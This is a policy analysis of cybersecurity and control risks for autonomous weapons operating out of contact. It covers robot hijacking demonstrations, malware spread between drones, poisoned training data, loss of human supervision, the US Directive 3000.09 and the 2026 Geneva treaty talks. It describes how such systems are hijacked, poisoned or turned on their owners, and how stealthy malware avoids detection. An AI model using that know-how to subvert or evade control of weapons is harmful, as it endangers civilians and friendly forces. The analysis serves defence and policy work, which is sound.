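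In a later live demonstration at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a team hijacked a humanoid robot with spoken commands and used it to infect a second robot that was not connected to any network, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that taking over the second robot took minutes, and that a robot walked up to a mannequin and hit it on the team's order. This is good evidence that being offline does not protect a machine whose short-range radio is on, but much weaker evidence about how far an infection would spread. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says the spread depends on how owners configure, patch and use their robots.

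*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in four-legged robots, models the spread as an epidemic. In a short interval Δ*t*, the chance that a healthy robot becomes infected is

1 − ∏(1 − β*S*ⱼΔ*t*)

Here β is the rate at which one infected robot successfully attacks a neighbour. *S*ⱼ is 1 if neighbour *j* is infected and 0 otherwise, and ∏ means multiplying the brackets for all neighbours in range. If *n* infected neighbours stay in range for time *t*, the expression becomes 1 − e^(−β*nt*).

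If β is 0.02 a minute, a drone that flies for 20 minutes beside one infected drone has a 33 per cent chance of catching the malware. At the same rate, infection is practically certain if the two spend ten hours next to each other in a storeroom with their radios on. Small weapons may therefore be more likely to infect each other before launch than during their brief flights. Switching off their radios in storage would be a simple precaution.

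An outbreak dies out if each infected weapon infects fewer than one other, on average, before it is cleaned or destroyed. With an average of 0.5, one infection leads to about two infected weapons in total. With 0.9 it leads to about ten, and above 1 it can spread through much of the fleet. Quarantine keeps this average low. *Spatial Firewalls* (2020), a study of malware in large wireless networks, proposes quarantine because the people who run the central network may not notice an infection that passes directly between devices. The 2026 survey found neither fleet-wide detection nor coordinated quarantine for robots. Weapons out of contact would have to manage both among themselves.

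*Canaries and Whistles* (2023) simulates this situation in a swarm of drones that all carry hidden malware in their firmware. Once active, the malware controls the drone completely until the defenders reclaim it. It switches at random between six behaviours, including taking over neighbours, using up all of a drone's bandwidth, blocking a neighbour and silently intercepting messages. In the simulation, the other drones always recognise the bandwidth attack as malicious. A real attacker who wanted to stay hidden would avoid behaviours that neighbours can easily recognise.

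A weapon that picked up malware while out of contact could also pass it to other weapons or to its control station when it reconnected. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) describes a talk by the researcher Nick Aleks on MAVLink, a set of rules that many drones and their control stations use to exchange messages. One of Aleks's approaches is to infect a single drone and use it against the other drones or the control station, which already trust it to some extent.

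How far this applies to weapons depends on how their makers design the links between them. Every Unitree robot contained the same built-in encryption keys, an elementary mistake that a competent weapons maker should avoid. But GAO's testers found default passwords on American weapons, which is also an elementary mistake. Weapons that coordinate an attack also have to accept some messages from each other, whereas a robot dog can do its job with Bluetooth switched off.

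### Wrong targets, grounded fleets and uncertain causes

The worst result would be an attack on civilians, vital infrastructure or the weapon's own side. Scharre expects enemies to have strong incentives to turn autonomous weapons on friendly forces. Soldiers ordered over the radio to attack their own side are likely to treat the order as an enemy trick, and they can dismiss target coordinates that match their own base as an error. An autonomous weapon can't make these judgments unless its designers have anticipated the case. If every weapon carries the same altered target profile, they could all make the same wrong attack.

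Vignard expects that even one such attack would make commanders lose trust in autonomous systems and might lead them to ground a whole class of weapons during the investigation. An enemy who could compromise only one weapon might therefore disable 100. If those weapons ran five different programs, commanders might have to ground only 20, provided they could quickly establish which program was at fault.

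Grounding works only for weapons that have not yet been launched or can still receive an order. A navy that found a flaw in all its underwater patrol vehicles could hold back any still in port, but those already submerged would continue until they next surfaced or their timers ran out.

Investigators would have to decide whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an attack, and each calls for a different response. A malfunction needs a repair, and human error needs better training. After an attack, the owners also have to find out how the intruder got in, and their government may want to retaliate. A weapon that was out of contact has sent back no record of its last hours, and if it exploded, it may have destroyed the evidence.

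An ordinary bug in shared software can make many weapons fail at the same moment, which looks like an attack. Scharre describes how all the onboard computers on eight American F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed the problem, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. If eight autonomous weapons failed like this near an enemy's coast, their owners might well blame the enemy.

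Information about earlier accidents would help investigators judge which cause was most likely, but little of it is public. Cummings (2026) writes that armed forces are unwilling to share the problems they have with AI on the battlefield, which makes it hard for policymakers to know where to draw red lines.

### The damage done before anyone can step in

Scharre argues that militaries should judge autonomous weapons by how much damage a failure could do, as well as by how often they fail. Even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a person may be more dangerous if its mistakes continue for longer or occur throughout a fleet.

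The argument compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and recognition software. Suppose that this software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. Its operator can stop further mistakes by firing no more of them.
- The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can hit only one.
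- A hypothetical drone with several missiles also searches a wide area, but sends each proposed target to a person for approval. One missile may go wrong before the operator notices the fault and stops the attacks.
- The same drone without human approval could continue attacking wrong targets until its missiles ran out.

In a fleet, the number of wrongful attacks before anyone steps in is roughly

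*N* × min(*m*, *rT*)

where *N* is the number of weapons with the fault, *m* is the number of shots each carries, *r* is how often each attacks a wrong target and *T* is the time until someone stops it. If 100 drones carry four missiles each and attack one wrong target an hour, a supervisor who stops them after ten minutes limits the damage to about 17 attacks. With no supervisor the total reaches 400.

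A low failure rate can also mislead. Scharre points out that a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft could mean hundreds of shoot-downs in a major campaign, which may bring millions of encounters with friendly aircraft. The rate itself may be little more than a guess. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from one in 100 among engineers to one in 100,000 among managers.

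According to Scharre, people make an armed force more resilient because they differ from one another. A single human error can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake. Scharre's main example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F-18, in Iraq in 2003. People were in control both times and did not prevent the shootdowns, but they were able to stop the system afterwards.

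Differences between operators help less when they all rely on the same information. An American test team has taken over operators' terminals. If an enemy did the same and showed 100 operators the same false picture, many of them might approve the same wrong attack. A person is a useful safeguard only if they have an independent way to check what the weapon reports and enough time to use it.

Scharre calls cutting a weapon's data link to keep hackers out "a strange choice". Cutting the link closes one route for an attack, but malware can still get in during maintenance, and nobody can then retake control of the weapon. In the example above, losing the supervisor raises the damage from 17 attacks to 400, so cutting the link reduces the average harm only if it makes a compromise at least 24 times less likely.

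That standard is hard to meet, but not impossible. In the earlier worked example, staying underwater cut the patrol vehicle's risk about a thousandfold when attacks came only by radio and at random moments, but hardly at all when the enemy knew the surfacing schedule or could reach the vehicle at the dock. Scharre's judgement is therefore sound for most weapons, but probably too sweeping for one that attackers can reach only through its radio.

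### Maschmeyer's case against relying on them

In *Subverting Skynet*, Maschmeyer (2022) considers whether autonomous weapons are worth having at all. He accepts that they promise to make force more lethal and war less costly. But logical rules and routines determine their behaviour, and these inevitably contain flaws. An enemy can use the flaws for subversion, which means making a system behave in ways its owners did not expect. Subversion could weaken the weapons, disable them or turn them against their makers.

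Maschmeyer identifies three ways to do this. An enemy can manipulate the algorithm while developers are designing it, poison the AI's training data, or manipulate the physical objects the weapon has learned to respond to. None of these requires a data link, so the argument applies fully to weapons out of contact.

Planners, commanders and soldiers in the field therefore face a basic uncertainty, because weapons that could win a war might also cause a defeat if the enemy is clever enough. Maschmeyer finds that no technical fix is available and so turns to two strategic remedies.

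One safeguard is counterintelligence, which means detecting, neutralising and pre-empting the enemy's attempts at subversion. The other is to keep human-controlled units strong enough to defeat the autonomous weapons if they go rogue. Both reduce the weapons' effectiveness and strategic value. Maschmeyer concludes that the strategic difficulties currently outweigh the opportunities, and recommends caution and more work on strategy.

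The claim about technical fixes is too strong for ordinary code. Formal verification had already kept hackers out of the critical parts of the HACMS helicopter, and AI now finds many flaws before an enemy can. The claim is more convincing for poisoned data and altered objects, because neither formal verification nor AI flaw-finding removes the weaknesses of a recognition model.

Poisoning is also a limited threat because, according to Cummings, the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows rules that people wrote, so it has no training data to poison. But this protection is shrinking. Cummings also reports major efforts to add systems that learn, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) states that a growing number of deployed weapons in the air, at sea and underwater already use machine learning.

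Maschmeyer's first remedy, counterintelligence, may catch a supplier's employee who is working for the enemy, but it is less likely to catch enemy soldiers painting a pattern on their own tanks. The cost of the second remedy, keeping human-controlled forces superior, depends on how many weapons could go rogue together. If 100 drones share one program, the army needs enough air defence to defeat all 100 at once. If they are split evenly among five independent programs, it could usually plan for 20. Varied software could therefore make this remedy much cheaper, though only where human-controlled forces are close enough to act.

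### The best case for fielding them

Maschmeyer's comparison looks different if an autonomous weapon would replace a remotely piloted one that an enemy can also disable. Besides the risk of hijacking, piloted drones share a vulnerability to jamming. An enemy can use a single jammer to stop every drone nearby that uses the same frequencies, without knowing of any secret flaw.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that jamming stops 70 of every 100 piloted drones but only 20 of every 100 that can finish the attack alone. Then 80 autonomous drones reach their targets, compared with 30 piloted ones. A 1 per cent chance of all the autonomous drones failing at once lowers their average only to 79.2. Piloted drones would do as well only if the chance of the whole autonomous fleet being disabled rose to 62.5 per cent. A shared flaw that only makes weapons fail is therefore a poor reason to prefer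 piloted drones under heavy jamming. A flaw that lets an enemy choose new targets for the weapons is a much stronger reason.

The best real-world evidence for this case comes from Ukraine, but mostly from drones that finish an attack on a target a person has picked. These drones are single-use and fly briefly, so operators who see several go wrong can stop launching them. Scharre notes the same safeguard for the HARM. This safeguard is far less useful for a weapon that stays out for weeks or carries many missiles.

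No public account from Ukraine describes an enemy turning a whole fleet of autonomous weapons on its owners. That is only mildly reassuring, because a fleet with a shared flaw can go years without an incident, and both sides have reasons to hide any that occur. The attack on the servers behind Russia's "1001" firmware shows that common drone software is already a target.

There are also other ways around jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them, which lets a pilot control them without radio, though the fibre limits their range and can break. Scharre suggests putting human controllers in vehicles near the fighting, with short-range links that are hard to jam. These links would carry little data, but enough for a person to approve targets. Neither method would help a submarine that spends weeks out of contact, where the choice may be between attacking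 autonomously and not attacking.

One country's caution would not stop others from acquiring these weapons. O'Neill (2024), in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, considers their spread inevitable because the technology is available and some users benefit from it. The simplest category in that analysis is weapons that are homemade or built to commercial specifications. Many makers, and even opposing armies, may well use the same components in these weapons, so an enemy could study a flaw on its own drones.

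The user of autonomous weapons benefits by losing fewer soldiers, but others may not benefit. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with machines makes an offensive war politically easier to wage because fewer soldiers die. They expect more small conflicts between equally matched rivals, and these could escalate. The prospect of losing fewer soldiers could be one reason a government starts a war it would otherwise have avoided.

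Scharre accepts that a weaker side, or a state whose survival is at stake, may reasonably take bigger risks with its weapons. For Ukraine, a 1 per cent chance of losing an entire type of drone may be worth accepting to have drones that work under jamming. A navy that sends armed vehicles to patrol a strait during a crisis has less to gain from letting them choose targets, and if they share a flaw, their failure could start the war the patrol was supposed to deter.

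## What do military policy and treaty talks require?

No treaty in force sets cybersecurity standards for autonomous weapons. The United States has fairly detailed public rules for its own weapons, and governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than ten years. Most of these rules concern what people do before launch, but they can still help a weapon that is out of contact if they lead designers to build in protection that works without outside messages.

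### Which American rules apply

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, took effect in January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

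The update must be consistent with the memorandum, which requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. If the Pentagon reads this standard literally, no weapon would meet it while out of contact. The Pentagon could instead decide that limits set before launch count as control.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would stop a supplier from sending new software to a weapon on its own authority, but it also adds an approval step to a repair that may already take months.

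The 2023 directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It excludes mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and cyber weapons. The directive would cover the patrol vehicle from the earlier examples if it carried torpedoes, but not if it only mapped the seabed. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

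CSIS wants the update to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Weapons that lose contact may still carry out their assignments, so an intruder in that software could send a whole group after the wrong targets, and nobody could correct them.

### Security and testing before launch

All weapons under the directive must have "appropriate" cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make a weapon harder to open, copy or alter. What counts as appropriate depends on how much harm an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Developers must also make weapons that use AI resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must repeat cyber tests and check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

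The directive leaves the standard for passing to officials and other Pentagon instructions. It sets no deadline for patching a known flaw and no minimum chance of detecting an intruder. Some of this freedom is justified because a missile that flies for four minutes and a submarine that patrols for six weeks need different protection. But outsiders cannot judge how well officials use it. Pentagon officials do not discuss which weapons have gone through the directive's senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

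That review applies to most autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. At the second stage they must verify, among other things, that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

This is the closest the directive comes to a rule on patching deployed weapons, but it doesn't specify where the weapon has to be during the update. Engineers might pass by loading a corrected program at the dock in an afternoon, although they couldn't do the same for a vehicle in the second week of its patrol. A better test would measure how long it takes to correct a fault after it is discovered, on the most isolated mission the weapon is designed for.

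The same officials must confirm that somebody will monitor the weapon's surroundings, data and use for changes that could cause failures. When a weapon is out of contact, this monitoring has to wait for its next report or its return.

### What happened to the rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) set an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as missiles on a drone. If communications degraded or failed, these weapons were not to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

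The 2023 version dropped this clause. It mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", as one possible cause alongside jamming, spoofing, cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures, but the definition says this does not mean "never engaging targets". The directive therefore does not require a weapon to hold its fire whenever it loses contact.

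The change is smaller than it looks. Under the 2012 directive, senior officials could already approve a weapon that did not follow the clause. A drone intended to choose its own targets after losing its link still normally needs senior approval under the 2023 directive, because it has an autonomous mode. But the 2023 directive dropped the plain instruction that required every designer of such a weapon to plan for a broken link.

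The list of weapons exempt from the senior review also grew. In 2012 it included supervised autonomous weapons that defended crewed bases, or crewed vehicles and ships from on board. The 2023 list adds networked defences placed away from the base or ship they protect, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Their supervisors are more likely to depend on a data link that an enemy can jam. These weapons may attack only equipment, not people, and their operators must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon fails. The directive counts degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, so a strict reader could conclude that a supervised weapon must stop when it loses contact with its supervisor, although the directive does not say so directly.

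Another clause is more useful when a weapon is out of contact. It requires the weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intended, or else to end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the weapon can't finish within those limits and can't reach an operator, it has to end the attack, so the clause works as a built-in limit. The 2012 version limited only the time. But the directive does not require hardware separate from the main computer to enforce either limit, and an intruder who controls that computer could remove both.

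Britain's Ministry of Defence set out a more general policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a paper on military AI. It requires human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or operating limits set in advance. The British paper is more explicit than the American directive that limits set before launch can count as human control, which would permit some weapons to work without contact with their operators. The security of those limits is especially important for such weapons, because the limits may be the only human control over them.

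### Does a patch need a new legal review?

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires similar reviews. Among other things, lawyers assess whether forces can direct the weapon at a specific military target, which for an autonomous weapon depends partly on its software.

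The 2023 directive requires legal reviews of the intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of a weapon but does not specify how large a modification must be to need one. Adding a length check to the patrol vehicle's chart software does not change what the vehicle attacks, so a new review would mostly cause delay. Retraining its recognition model could make it mistake fishing boats for warships more often than the version the lawyers approved, so retraining calls for another review even if it fixes a security problem.

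A newly discovered flaw is harder to deal with, because the directive's requirement to review modifications does not clearly cover a weapon that nobody has modified. Suppose the lawyers approved the vehicle partly because it could not leave a small area, and a researcher then finds a way for outsiders to remove that limit. The lawyers' reason for approving the vehicle is no longer sound, even though its software is unchanged.

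Reopening a weapon's legal review for every flaw would be impractical now that AI tools find so many. A reasonable rule would be to reopen it when an attacker could use a flaw to change what the weapon attacks or to disable a limit that the review relied on. Commanders have a separate duty under the laws of war to take precautions in attack, so they should consider a serious known flaw before launch even if the lawyers have not finished. Neither measure can change a weapon that has already been launched, unless it makes contact again.

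The rule on senior approval has a similar gap. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. A new exploit could count as a countermeasure, but the rule does not require new approval if the weapon itself has not been modified.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not cover the legal review, but the 2023 version omits this limit. The legal review is probably still required, because the directive also mandates it in a section to which the waiver does not apply. The duty to design in cybersecurity probably still applies for the same reason, but a waiver would remove the senior officials' check that engineers had done that work. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.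 A US legislative provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, sets out notification requirements for them.

### A smaller test office

Much of this depends on DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Under the directive, it sets standards for realistic tests, evaluates the weapons it oversees and approves their operational test plans. It also tells the services what data to collect afterwards and how far they must retest a weapon when its software changes.

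The 2012 directive required testing after any further change. The 2023 version requires "appropriate" testing, as directed by DOT&E. If a patch gives a weapon a new operating state, such as one in which it keeps moving but does not fire, testers must find out how it behaves in that state. If a patch changes how the weapon moves between states, the office may order new operational tests of the whole system. This flexibility could speed up small, urgent patches, but it relies on people with the time and skill to recognise which patches are small.

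In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. Meanwhile, the number of patches that need a decision is likely to grow as AI finds more flaws.

NSPM-11 orders defence and intelligence officials to draw up standard methods for testing military AI and to plan a test range for it. Standard methods may save testers some work because they would not have to design each test from scratch, but they would still have to run the tests on the weapon's own hardware.

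### How hacking dropped out of the Geneva draft

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the mine rules described earlier. A group of government experts does the detailed work. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed 11 guiding principles. One asks states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons to consider physical security and other safeguards, including cybersecurity against hacking or data spoofing. The principles are not binding, and a state could "consider" a safeguard and then leave it out.

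In 2023 the experts concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons attack and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then drafted possible rules. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains much more on time limits and deactivation than the 2019 principles but nothing on hacking, spoofing or cybersecurity. At consultations the next month, participants pointed out that it also lacked agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records.

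The table lists the measures in the draft that matter most for a weapon out of contact.

| Measure in the draft | Would it help out of contact? |
|---|---|
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Yes, if the weapon enforces them and an intruder cannot change them |
| Timely deactivation, or a built-in way for the weapon to stop itself | Only if the designers choose the built-in way |
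| No significant change to mission parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention | It restrains software that learns, but may not cover changes by an enemy |
| Legal review of changes that significantly affect targeting | Only before launch or between missions |
| Investigation of incidents that may have broken the law | Only afterwards, if enough evidence survives |

Limiting the number of attacks each drone can make could reduce the harm from a shared flaw. In an earlier example, 100 unsupervised drones with four missiles each made 400 wrongful attacks. If a separate switch in each drone allowed only one attack per mission, the total could not exceed 100, whatever the intruder did to the main computer. Uncompromised drones would also be limited to one attack per mission.

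Under the draft's measure on deactivation, a state should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a radio stop command alone would satisfy the measure, although an enemy could jam it. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would help isolated weapons by requiring them to be able to stop themselves as well. The draft also takes its terms for self-destruction and self-deactivation from the mine rules but leaves out those rules' time limits and maximum failure rates.

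The measure on mission parameters has a similar problem. It is meant to prevent a weapon from changing its own mission without human intervention, for instance by learning from what it encounters. But an enemy who hacks the weapon and replaces its target list is also intervening. The drafters surely did not mean to allow this, and specifying authorised people would make that clear.

The draft prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. This prohibition might cover serious security flaws, although it does not name them. If a navy knows that an enemy can choose new targets for the navy's vehicles, it would find it hard to claim that it can limit their effects. The rule would be easier to apply to a known flaw than to a zero-day, and in either case it works by preventing the weapon's use.

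The draft also requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the experts that it does not read such phrases as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other governments could reject that reading, but a rule requiring constant control would ban weapons from operating out of contact.

The December wording was not final; the experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Dutch foreign minister called the agreement among 128 states an important step, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report as heavily watered down.

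### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Before the meeting, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. During the meeting, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, JURIST reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Supporters argued that existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, warned in March that technology would overtake governments if they waited, according to Reuters (2026).

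Russia and the United States both opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia also raised procedural objections. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could block a decision that most others wanted.

Løvold describes how the proposal became weaker on the last night. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the plan was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with the instrument's legal status undecided. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

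The experts will therefore work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

A binding treaty would not necessarily do more for weapons out of contact than a voluntary standard. If the treaty kept the words "and/or", a state could comply by relying entirely on a radio command. A voluntary standard that called for a separate timer and a protected limit on attacks could be more useful, if armed forces followed it. Governments can use the next two years of talks to add such details and to restore the 2019 reference to hacking and data spoofing.

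Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to look outside the convention. A separate treaty would not need Russian or American consent, so its supporters could write stricter rules on shutdown and cybersecurity. However, the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
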